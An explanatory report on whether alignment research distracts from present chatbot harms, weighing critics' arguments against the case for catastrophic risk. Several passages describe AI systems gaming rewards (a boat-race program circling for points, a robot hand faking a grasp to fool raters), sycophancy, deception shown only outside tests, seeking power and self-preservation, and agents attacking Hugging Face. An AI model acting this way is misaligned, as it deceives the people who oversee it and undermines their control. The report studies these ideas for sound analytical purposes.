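# Is AI alignment a distraction from how people use chatbots?

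## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Many people took up this work because they fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could do damage too great to reverse. Their critics think this danger is remote. They think the AI problem that matters is that people already confide in chatbots and come to depend on them, and that the sensible response is to restrict that use. They consider alignment research irrelevant at best and a distraction at worst.

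The dispute predates the current argument about chatbots. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how some researchers who work on reducing the harms of AI objected strongly, arguing that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of damage the industry was already doing. These critics usually meant bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers. Critics who focus on chatbots make a narrower objection and propose a more definite remedy.

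### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting the numbers in a very large network, using a huge quantity of writing. For each passage, the program compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, then shifts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After enough training, the model assigns a high probability to "Paris" when given the text "The capital of France is". To produce a whole paragraph, the software picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

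At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because questions often appear in lists, as on exam papers. Developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further, first on written examples of good answers and then, usually, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that second step, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. A second model that predicts people's ratings often does most of the comparing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the method is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. The method can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

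A chatbot is a product that people use by conversing with it, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Character.AI, and is built on a model of this kind. A companion chatbot is one that people use, or that a company designs, as a friend, partner or confidant. Much of a chatbot lies outside the model, including the standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, the record it keeps of earlier conversations, and the rules on who may open an account. Legislators can regulate all of these without anyone having to retrain the model.

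An AI agent pursues a task over many steps with tools, often without anyone talking to it. It can use the same model as a chatbot, but the software around the model treats some of its output as commands (open this page, run this code), carries them out, and feeds the results back in as new text. The model then produces the next command, and the loop repeats until the task is done. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe agency, roughly, as the ability to take sequences of actions towards longer-term goals without human supervision, which makes it a matter of degree.

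OpenAI's products show how quickly autonomy has increased. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an agent that could plan and buy the ingredients of a Japanese breakfast for four, but only when a user asked. The agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, called "dots", run continuously in the background, each on its own cloud computer and with access to more than 4,000 apps. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) gives the example of a dot that detects an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval. By December, dots could also sign in to websites with the user's permission and pay for purchases, though the user had to confirm each payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). People reach their dots through ChatGPT, so a single product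 now includes both a chatbot and agents. A rule about conversations with minors would cover the chatbot but might not cover what the agents do.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers mostly use "alignment" for a technical aim, building a system that tries to do what its developers or users intend. Newspapers and company announcements often use the word to mean roughly that a product behaves acceptably, refuses dangerous requests and doesn't insult anyone. A system can easily meet one definition without meeting the other, and in a good part of the dispute, people answer a claim made in one sense by using the word in the other.

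Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and it works so well that a lonely fourteen-year-old gives up his evenings with friends. A child-safety campaigner calls the chatbot misaligned. An alignment researcher answers that it does exactly what the company built it to do, so the fault lies in the company's aims and there is no alignment failure. The campaigner concludes that alignment researchers don't care about children, and the researcher concludes that she hasn't understood the technical problem. Yet they agree on every fact of the case, and both are right, because she means that the product behaves unacceptably and he means that it follows its developer's intention.

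The same confusion can make a product look better than it is. A company may train a model to be courteous and call it aligned, though nobody knows how it would act as an agent with a week-long task and the passwords to a firm's accounts. Someone whose only experience of alignment is a chatbot refusing to write a murder scene for a novel might reasonably wonder why anyone would spend a career on it.

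Even the technical sense leaves open whose intentions count, and which of them. The chatbot in the example follows its developer's intentions and may also follow the boy's wishes of the moment, since he keeps coming back, but it hardly serves his interests. Bristow and colleagues complain that "alignment" can refer to a person's goals, interests, stated preferences or the preferences that behaviour reveals, and that these can differ. They also find the word euphemistic when people apply it to, say, a biased automated decision about somebody's job prospects. These complaints are fair, and the remedy is to say each time who intends what. Below, "alignment" has the technical sense unless qualified.

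### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the most extreme kind, the risk of extinction or something equally irreversible. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. If people permanently lost the power to decide their own future, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

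Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "catastrophic risks" loosely, to mean risks of large-scale harm. Their examples include bioterrorism, cyberterrorism and autonomous warfare, where people do the harm and AI makes it easier. They distinguish these from arguments that advanced systems would themselves be dangerous, because more capable systems will act for longer without supervision and may pursue goals that conflict with human flourishing. Alignment research mainly addresses the danger from the systems themselves. It offers much less protection against terrorists, who would want a system that faithfully does what its user intends. Alignment and catastrophic risk are therefore different subjects, though both sides sometimes argue as if they were the same.

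### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The newest figure, from a press briefing on 2 December, is "more than 1.2 billion" for ChatGPT, of whom over 100 million pay, according to Mediasat, citing Business Insider. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's past announcements, starting with 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and passing 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Weekly users have grown twelvefold in about three years.

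These are the company's own counts, and a weekly user count treats someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT every night. Still, the uses have broadened. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, said that people first came mostly for help with writing and coding and over the past year moved into everyday lookups, including finance and health, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

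*OpenAI משנה כיוון* (Arutz Sheva, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 35 million weekly users for the tools that OpenAI sells for professional work, or roughly one for every 34 ChatGPT users. This is not the ratio of agents to chatbots, because not every work tool is an agent and one person can run several agents at once. If exposure means the number of people in conversation, chatbots account for far more of it. But a count of users is almost useless for measuring actions taken without supervision.

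The best recent source on children is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media. The survey covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States in March 2026. It found that 86% use AI and 24% use it daily, but it counted AI summaries in search results as AI use, and 75% of the children had used or interacted with those. The share who used chatbots was 67%, rising from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 77% at ages 16 and 17.

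Among the children who use AI, 37% had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems, just under a third of all the children in the survey. A quarter of that group said they sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (August 2026) reports a newer survey that deals only with schoolwork, for which 70% of American teenagers said they use AI. None of these figures measures harm, but a harm that affected only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users would still affect 1.2 million people.

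### Four claims in one word

To call alignment a distraction is to say several things at once. The position divides into four claims:

- Harm claim: everyday chatbot use is the most serious AI problem.
- Doubt claim: AI catastrophe is too unlikely or too speculative to guide policy.
- Displacement claim: attention to catastrophe and alignment reduces attention to present harm.
- Remedy claim: restricting use does more good than alignment research.

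In the remedy claim, a use restriction is a rule on who may use a chatbot, for what, or with which features. For example, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 bars companies from offering minors chatbots that pretend to be human or build emotional dependency, as Scary Mommy reported in *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). Such a rule changes the product but not the goals the model has learned.

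The rest of this report presents the rival cases and then tests the four claims separately, because any one of them could be true even if the other three were false.

A person can accept the harm claim without accepting anything else on the list. For example, a child psychiatrist who sees patients in trouble with chatbots every week might consider such harm the most serious problem AI has caused. She might also think catastrophe is likely enough that governments should plan for it, and see no sign that this planning leaves her patients worse off. She might expect research into how models learn their goals to help her patients more than any age limit would.

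An engineer might hold only the doubt claim of the four. He regards talk of extinction as science fiction, but he doesn't think it keeps anyone from working on other problems. The AI problem that worries him is police surveillance, and he has no particular worry about chatbots. He would fund alignment research ahead of restrictions because businesses need software that does what they intend.

Someone who fears catastrophe above everything can accept the displacement claim, that alignment takes attention away from how people use chatbots, without objecting to it. A legislator's aide may admit that each hearing on runaway AI takes the place of one on companion chatbots, and still think this is the right choice because she considers catastrophe the more serious problem and alignment research the better remedy.

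Someone can also think catastrophe is likely, and far worse than anything a chatbot does, and still want chatbots restricted first. Alignment may be so hard that another year of research would change little, whereas a legislature could pass an age limit this session. The worst problem isn't necessarily the one where the next year of effort would do the most good. Someone who reasons this way need not believe that alignment researchers take anything from child-safety campaigners, who may well draw on different money and people.

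People seldom hold just one of these claims. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the likelihood people assign to out-of-control AI is arguably one of the root differences between the camps, and that it contributes to their disagreements about how to divide resources and whether the division is zero-sum at all. Combining the claims is understandable, but it leads to bad inferences. Evidence that chatbots have hurt children has no bearing on whether catastrophe is likely, and a convincing argument for catastrophe would not show that restrictions on chatbots fail.

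This independence has a limit, which depends on what "most serious" means. If it means the most expected deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction already amounts to about eight million, so it is hard to believe in even that small a chance and still put chatbots first. Someone who gives priority to people already suffering, or who distrusts calculations built on guessed probabilities, can do both without contradiction. Counting injuries will not settle this part of the dispute. Bristow and colleagues report roughly this kind of difference between the camps. Those who fear catastrophe tend toward utilitarian values, while the other camp is more concerned for the worst off.

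The charge of distraction depends mainly on the displacement claim, that alignment research takes attention, money or talent away from problems with how people use chatbots. Without that displacement, the research might still be a waste, but it would not be a distraction. Critics must also show that those resources would have done more good elsewhere.

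## The case for restricting chatbots first

People have confided in chatbots for as long as chatbots have existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the words around it by a fixed rule. If somebody typed that she was unhappy, it might print a question about how long she had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase inviting her to go on. The program had no representation of what unhappiness is, but people who knew they were typing to a program still responded as if it understood them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

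Some psychiatrists welcomed ELIZA as a step towards automatic therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there are tasks nobody should give a computer, however well it might perform them. He objected above all to replacing a person with a machine in work that depends on respect, understanding and love. He thought that judging and counselling require wisdom, which people get from living a human life. He also wanted people to avoid any use of computers with irreversible and unforeseeable side effects, unless it met a pressing need that nothing else could meet.

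Better chatbots would not weaken Weizenbaum's argument. He had already granted that a machine might do a counsellor's job well, so a trial showing that a chatbot comforts people as well as a counsellor does would give him no reason to change his mind. But his argument rests on a moral premise that many users would reject. It is also mainly an argument against replacing people with machines, and someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning may have no counsellor for it to replace.

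In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic in 2023, the Tufts University philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a narrower ban on software that passes for a human being. He calls these counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", capable of destroying economies and human freedom, and says the law must forbid creating them, in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. He compares them to forged money. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it, and if enough forgeries circulate, shopkeepers stop trusting genuine notes too. Similarly, if any stranger online might be a program, people have less reason to trust the strangers who are real.

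Dennett's ban on counterfeit people would not solve the problem Weizenbaum saw with ELIZA, whose users knew it was a program. A companion chatbot labeled as a machine on every screen is not a counterfeit person, but a lonely user may still come to depend on it. New York's new law on minors treats impersonation and dependency as separate problems.

### Present harms and imagined ones

*AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2024) explicitly criticizes alignment research, which neither Weizenbaum nor Dennett was criticizing. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the article, which the magazine printed under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

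Hanna and Bender argue that a language model produces fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. They compare it to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question, because the reader supplies whatever meaning the answer has. On this view, a machine that goes rogue and destroys humanity is a fantasy, and the research that seems to support it is mostly company publicity. They point out that OpenAI claimed GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data but refused to describe the data, so nobody outside the company could test the claim. They say regulators who take such reports seriously focus on imaginary dangers instead of wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by software that manages workers, and deepfake pornography.

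The complaint about secrecy is fair, and people who fear catastrophe have as much reason to make it. The argument that AI isn't dangerous because it doesn't understand anything is much weaker, since an AI agent's software can carry out a command to delete a database whether or not the AI understands the command.

Hanna and Bender are also difficult to cite in favour of restricting chatbots, because most of their examples don't involve them. An age limit on Character.AI wouldn't help a man whom police arrest because software matched his face to the wrong photograph. Hanna and Bender's complaints about language models include the flood of plausible false text, the use of artists' and authors' work without payment, and the traumatic, badly paid labour of labelling toxic material. But these concern how companies build and sell the models, so restricting who may use chatbots would do little to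 address them.

In Disconnect in October 2025, the technology critic Paris Marx compared two events from the same week. People including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Meanwhile, a fake news report spread through Ireland, showing the leading presidential candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing days before the vote. The press focused on the statement. Marx thinks the companies planned for this, because warning about a future machine let them appear responsible while selling the present one, and that governments eager for investment willingly followed the "red herring". In the meantime, people become dependent on chatbots, and some of them break down or kill themselves.

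The statement doesn't seem to serve the companies in the way Marx describes, since it calls for governments to forbid something that several of them say they are trying to build. Even if a company profits from a warning, the warning may be true. Marx's argument about timing is much better. Governments regulated social media late, after billions of people and whole industries had come to rely on it, and by then they could make only small changes. Chatbots are spreading in the same way, so a restriction that is practical this year may be impossible in five years. This is a reason to restrict chatbots early, but it is less clearly a reason to restrict them before AI agents, because businesses are coming to rely on agents too.

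Age limits would not satisfy Marx, who has criticised governments for relying on them for social media when adults are harmed too. Marx wants all generative AI reined in, including image and video generators as well as chatbots.

### The conversation as a cause of harm

In a paper presented at a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing in June 2026, Ghosh and colleagues say they think the trouble lies in conversation itself as the standard way of using AI, rather than in particular bad products that a government can deal with. By "chatbot" they mean general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, not customer-service bots or specialised assistants. They describe a chain of causes that begins with how a chatbot answers a question.

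A search engine returns a list of pages, which shows the user that sources exist and may disagree, whereas a chatbot usually returns one answer with no sign that somebody or something chose what to include and what to leave out. Asking a different chatbot may not help much. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues asked models of different sizes and from different developers for a metaphor for time, and all of them gave one of the same two answers. Users can't inspect how the model arrived at its answer, and chatbots tend to finish by offering a next step, which makes it feel natural to move on and slightly awkward to object.

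Chatbots sound authoritative, so people stop checking their answers. Even people who catch a chatbot's errors in their own field often go on trusting it in fields they don't know. Older tools left part of the thinking visible. A spreadsheet's formulas show its assumptions, and a programmer has to specify exactly what she wants. A chatbot compresses the framing of a problem, the weighing of evidence and the conclusion into a few smooth paragraphs, so people who rely on it get less practice at each.

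Employers then make the habit compulsory, and some reward staff for using AI as much as possible, whether or not it improves their work. Heavy use attracts investment, which pays for data centres and more chatbots, while other kinds of AI become harder to find and fund. This leads people back to chatbots, and the cycle repeats.

Ghosh and colleagues trace two groups of harms to the loop. The first affects individuals, who lose skills, tire themselves out checking answers they don't trust, and change what they expect from friendship and care. A student may open a chatbot for help with homework and end up telling it about his depression because it is always available and agreeable. A therapist who handled that conversation badly would answer to a professional body, but nobody is clearly accountable when a chatbot does. Chatbots also make it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people,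 because users can ask for them in plain language. The wider harms are pollution, a concentration of economic power, and lost jobs, especially the junior tasks through which beginners learn a trade. Ghosh and colleagues cite an estimate that American data centres caused $6.7 billion in public health costs in 2023.

The chain is most convincing near its beginning. The single confident answer, the missing sources and the drift from homework to confession are all plainly connected to conversation. The connection is loose for data centres, since an agent that writes code all night with nobody talking to it uses the same electricity, and Ghosh and colleagues concede that rising power bills are not unique to chatbots. It is also loose for fake nudes, since some websites that produce them require only an uploaded photograph.

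They also assembled the chain from other people's studies and did not test it as a whole. The obvious test would give one group a chatbot and another group the same model behind a different interface, such as a list of competing answers with sources for each, and compare how much people in each group check answers, learn and confide. They call for design research of roughly this kind. They acknowledge that the long-term effects on thinking and relationships have not been studied, and that conversation helps some users, including language learners and people with certain disabilities.

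What they propose is mostly redesign. They describe four approaches:

- **Non-conversational systems:** tools built for one job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, or interfaces with sliders, simulations and structured queries that let a user see how the output changes with the input.
- **Modular infrastructure:** separate components with defined inputs and outputs inside existing software, so that an auditor can examine one part and an institution can replace it without changing everything else.
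- **Higher-agency chatbots:** chatbots that offer several answers where a question has several, give their sources, and block harmful images earlier.
- **Policy:** public purchasing that favours transparent tools, protection for workers who label data, environmental rules for data centres, and publicly funded computing power.

Only the policy item contains anything like a use restriction, and even that item covers purchasing and labour at greater length than who may use a chatbot. The paper's aim is to give people better tools. Its principle is that the user should choose a tool for a defined subtask, inspect the result and do the surrounding thinking, and this applies to more than chatbots. An agent working unattended in the background departs from that principle further than a chatbot does, so replacing chatbots with agents would hardly count as progress by that standard.

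### Safety outside the model

Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the harm to the interface. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety depends on what surrounds a model. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and therefore powerful but controllable by ordinary means.

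Narayanan and Kapoor's central example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. An attacker collects what a company's employees have posted online, picks a target, has a model write a persuasive email, and later uses the stolen password. Marketing departments also write persuasive emails, and only the attacker's plan, which the model has no access to, makes this one part of an attack. A model that refused to write any persuasive email would be useless, so a useful model will sometimes help a criminal. The effective defences are therefore email filters, browser warnings and staff training. Training a model to refuse still has some use, they say, because it reduces harmful output and slows down casual offenders.

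An earlier post of theirs was titled "AI safety is not a model property". *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects only that this claim is too broad. It argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes judgement. The 2025 essay's concession to model alignment brings it close to this view.

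The phishing example concerns misuse, where the missing information is what a criminal intends. If a system is misaligned, it pursues a goal its developer never intended, and examining the system's surroundings may not reveal that goal. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a separate argument about misalignment. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them or ran red lights, it would be switched off and redesigned long before anybody let it run a factory. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, and that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they treat this as an engineering problem and say AI itself can help detect it. In the September 2025 restatement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they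 go further and say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

The argument depends on companies extending a system's powers that gradually, and on a deceptive system failing the early tests. If either assumption is wrong, the argument is much weaker.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements would settle whether it would hit. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on choices nobody has made yet, so research can't settle it in the same way. Astronomers kept observing YR4 because the risk was uncertain. Likewise, if research can show whether misalignment is a real danger, then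 calling the danger speculative is a reason to fund some of that research. Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for more research on AI risks, though with more attention to how people use AI.

They also argue that a technology does good or harm when people put it to use, and that use spreads slowly. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages they distinguish. Making a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Regulators can intervene at each stage. Yet the writers who draw this distinction name AI companions and "AI psychosis", delusions that seem to grow out of chatbot conversations, as effects that surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised. Only a month later, Marx used a faked video in an election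 as the leading example of real harm. Both can be right, since one alarming video does not mean the result was manipulated, but their different choices show how little agreement there is on which present harms matter most.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see governments strengthen society's defences than restrict who may build powerful models. They object in particular to limits on freedom that rest on contested beliefs. They apply this objection to licences for AI developers, but an adult who wants to talk to a companion chatbot every evening could object to chatbot restrictions on the same grounds. In the subtitle of their May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they ask readers not to skip "the hard work of AI governance".

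### Distrust of the laboratories

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is more dismissive of catastrophe and much angrier with the companies. He published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in autumn 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport answers that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. The companies hope their models will write better versions of themselves, which he regards as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

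He argues that the belief is still dangerous because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will worry less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this attitude for the attack that OpenAI's agents made in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and expects more "cyber mayhem" if nothing changes. He wants outsiders to intervene, and insists that this need not delay AI in general, since language models have contributed little to game-playing programs, protein research and self-driving cars.

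Newport asserts in a short post that superintelligence is far off, but does little to prove it. His worry about recklessness doesn't depend on that claim, and it becomes more serious if he is wrong, because careless companies would then be close to something far more dangerous. Like the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, he wants leading laboratories to slow down, but for nearly the opposite reason. He says nothing about loneliness or how people use chatbots at home, so someone who quotes him in support of restricting companion chatbots is using his doubt about superintelligence but not his remedy.

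### Who holds which claim

These authors often appear together as a single camp. Set against the four claims, they look rather different.

| | Harm claim | Doubt claim | Displacement claim | Remedy claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | In part: some uses are wrong in themselves | No position | No | In part: would bar some tasks |
| Dennett | Yes, for software that passes as a person | No | No | In part: would ban impersonation |
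| Hanna and Bender | No: present AI harms, mostly without chatbots | Yes | Yes | No: regulation of AI harms generally |
| Marx | In part: all generative AI | Yes | Yes | In part: rein in all generative AI |
| Ghosh and colleagues | In part: no ranking against other AI dangers | No position | No | In part: mainly redesign |
| Newport | No: cyberattacks worry him more | Yes | No | No: restrain the laboratories |
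| Narayanan and Kapoor | No: inequality, job losses, concentrated power | Yes, as "speculative" | In part | No: defences around the model |

Nobody here fully holds all four claims, though Marx comes closest. The remedy claim has the least support because it requires comparing restrictions on use with alignment research, and hardly anyone does that. Narayanan and Kapoor do prefer secure infrastructure and good institutions to alignment, but limits on chatting have little to do with either.

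Their arguments make a stronger case together than any one of them does alone. Weizenbaum held that some relationships are bad candidates for automation even when the machine performs well. The conversational form encourages reliance whatever the quality of the model, so waiting for better models won't remove the problem. A legislature can change that form now, without a scientific breakthrough, but will find it harder once schools, employers and families have come to depend on it. Catastrophe depends on conditions that research may yet rule out. Someone can accept the combined case and still believe that catastrophe is possible.

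Chatbots are a good place to begin, but that leaves open how much alignment research to do at the same time, if any.

### The argument from human frailty

One way to fill the gap is to argue that ordinary work on human failings already addresses the risk of catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews, without attributing it to any one person, and call it the Argument from Human Frailty. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. This is a possible source of bias, but the paper's objections can be judged on their merits.

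"Frailty" covers a great deal here. It includes ignorance, bias and forgetfulness, vices such as selfishness and recklessness, and the failings of whole organisations. A company that releases a companion chatbot without wondering how a depressed teenager might use it shows frailty in design. The teenager's father, who assumes that a popular app must be safe, shows frailty in use, and a legislature that ignores the matter until a child dies shows frailty in regulation. The argument runs as follows:

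1. AI poses an existential risk only if there is human frailty.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the existential risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the existential risk by reducing those frailties.
4. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway, apart from existential risk.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

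On this view, there is little need to spend significant resources on catastrophic scenarios. This appeals to critics of alignment research because they don't have to prove that catastrophe is impossible. They can argue that careless companies, credulous users and slow regulators are the problem either way, and that fixing these problems would deal with both current chatbots and anything worse that follows.

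Swoboda and colleagues doubt the fifth premise. A good reason to do one thing is not a reason to neglect another, so a defender would have to show that we can't do both. The work that defenders recommend may also depend on the work they dismiss. Suppose everyone agrees that a company's carelessness in giving AI agents access to its systems is a dangerous frailty. To correct it, somebody must find out which kinds of access are dangerous by studying what an agent with the wrong goal would do with them, and those are the scenarios that defenders say need little attention.

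They offer possible counterexamples to the first premise. Several groups of researchers, unaware of one another, might each publish results that are sensible and harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Or AI systems might do part of the research, so that no person directly made some of the fateful decisions. In cases like these, it is hard to identify a person who failed.

The best reply is that people did fail. Researchers who combine results without thinking about the danger are careless, and so are those who hand research over to AI without supervising it. Swoboda and colleagues grant that this reply has merit, but it keeps the premise true by making it too broad to give any guidance. If every counterexample is another case of frailty, then all harm from any technology comes from frailty, and "reduce human frailty" means little more than "prevent harm". To make the premise useful,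 the defender has to name particular failings and measures against them. The objection to the fifth premise then applies again, because working out those measures may require a close study of how AI could escape control.

The second premise is less secure than it seems, because something can be necessary for a disaster without being anything we can change. No bridge would fall without gravity, for example, but engineers don't try to reduce gravity. Swoboda and colleagues also question whether people can overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading figures in the field, disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which gives us little reason to trust anyone to see it coming. But alignment researchers are human too. If people are too fallible to regulate AI competently, they may also be too fallible to build an AI system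 that reliably does what they intend, or to notice when they have failed.

The remaining argument is more modest but still helps the case for starting with chatbots. Some failings are worth correcting even if AI never threatens catastrophe, such as a company's habit of releasing a product to millions of people before testing how it behaves. But a rule that forbids fourteen-year-olds to use a companion chatbot restricts only the company's youngest customers and doesn't address that habit. Anyone who cites human frailty to justify restricting chatbots has to explain why the restrictions should apply to users when so many of the failings are those of the people who make the chatbots.

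## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

The fear of losing control of machines is older than ELIZA. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner might go bankrupt making bottles nobody would buy before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory would work as programmed, but the owner had given it a purpose slightly different from the one he had in mind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes both passages.

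The modern argument replaces the factory with a system that makes plans and could obstruct anyone who tried to stop it. The argument has four steps. First, developers can't specify a goal exactly, or be sure that training will produce it. Second, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more power, and can't reach it if it is switched off. Third, a system may become too capable for people to check. Fourth, any resulting mistake may be permanent.

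Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets this out most carefully. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on existential risk. He considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to show what they would gain from power over people. He expects companies to build such systems mainly because they would be useful. A manufacturer would rather have a system run its factory than give it good advice about running it. But he gives some weight to the possibility of collections of specialised programs doing this work instead, and says he would find that very comforting.

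### Goals that developers didn't choose

Developers often reward a system for what Carlsmith calls a proxy, something that usually accompanies what they want, because they can't measure what they want directly. In one experiment, developers wanted a program to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated a system's attempts to grasp an object, and it learned to move its hand to make it look to them as if it were grasping the object. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same weakness because it rewards whatever the raters approve of, and they can judge only what they can see and understand.

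Even a perfect reward might not give a system the goal its developers intended. Suppose developers want a system to escape from mazes and reward it only for reaching the exit. If every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead. Nobody will notice the difference until the system meets a maze with the arrow somewhere else, because many different goals can produce the same score in training. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but still produced people who use birth control.

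This concern can sound out of date, because a current chatbot can explain at length what its user probably meant. It seems unlikely to misread an instruction as badly as the boat program did. Carlsmith replies that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. A swindler may know exactly what his customers want without trying to provide it. If developers rewarded an agent with bananas whenever it did what people asked, it might become very good at working out what people want, but still do it only for the bananas.

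In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis objects that sycophancy shows models deferring to people too much, which is hardly how a ruthless schemer would behave. He adds that ordinary techniques have cut catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year, but he cites no measurements. Sycophancy is poor evidence of safety, because a sycophantic model has learned to win approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful. It does count against the idea that every wrong goal is murderous. How often training produces a seriously wrong goal is, as Carlsmith says, an open empirical question.

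### Why power would help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed two ideas that help explain how a machine with the wrong goal could become dangerous, even if it hated no one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists several of these, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming better at reasoning and acquiring resources.

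A common objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a really intelligent system would see that killing people is wrong. Carlsmith answers with a chess program whose goal is to lose. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and it wouldn't start trying to win just because winning is the proper aim of chess. He allows that intelligence and decent goals might tend to go together in practice, since the thesis concerns only what is possible.

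An OpenAI experiment showed convergence on a small scale. OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and later to lock away the ramps before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith warns against reading much into such a simple world, and notes that the designers seem to have been testing for this kind of tool use.

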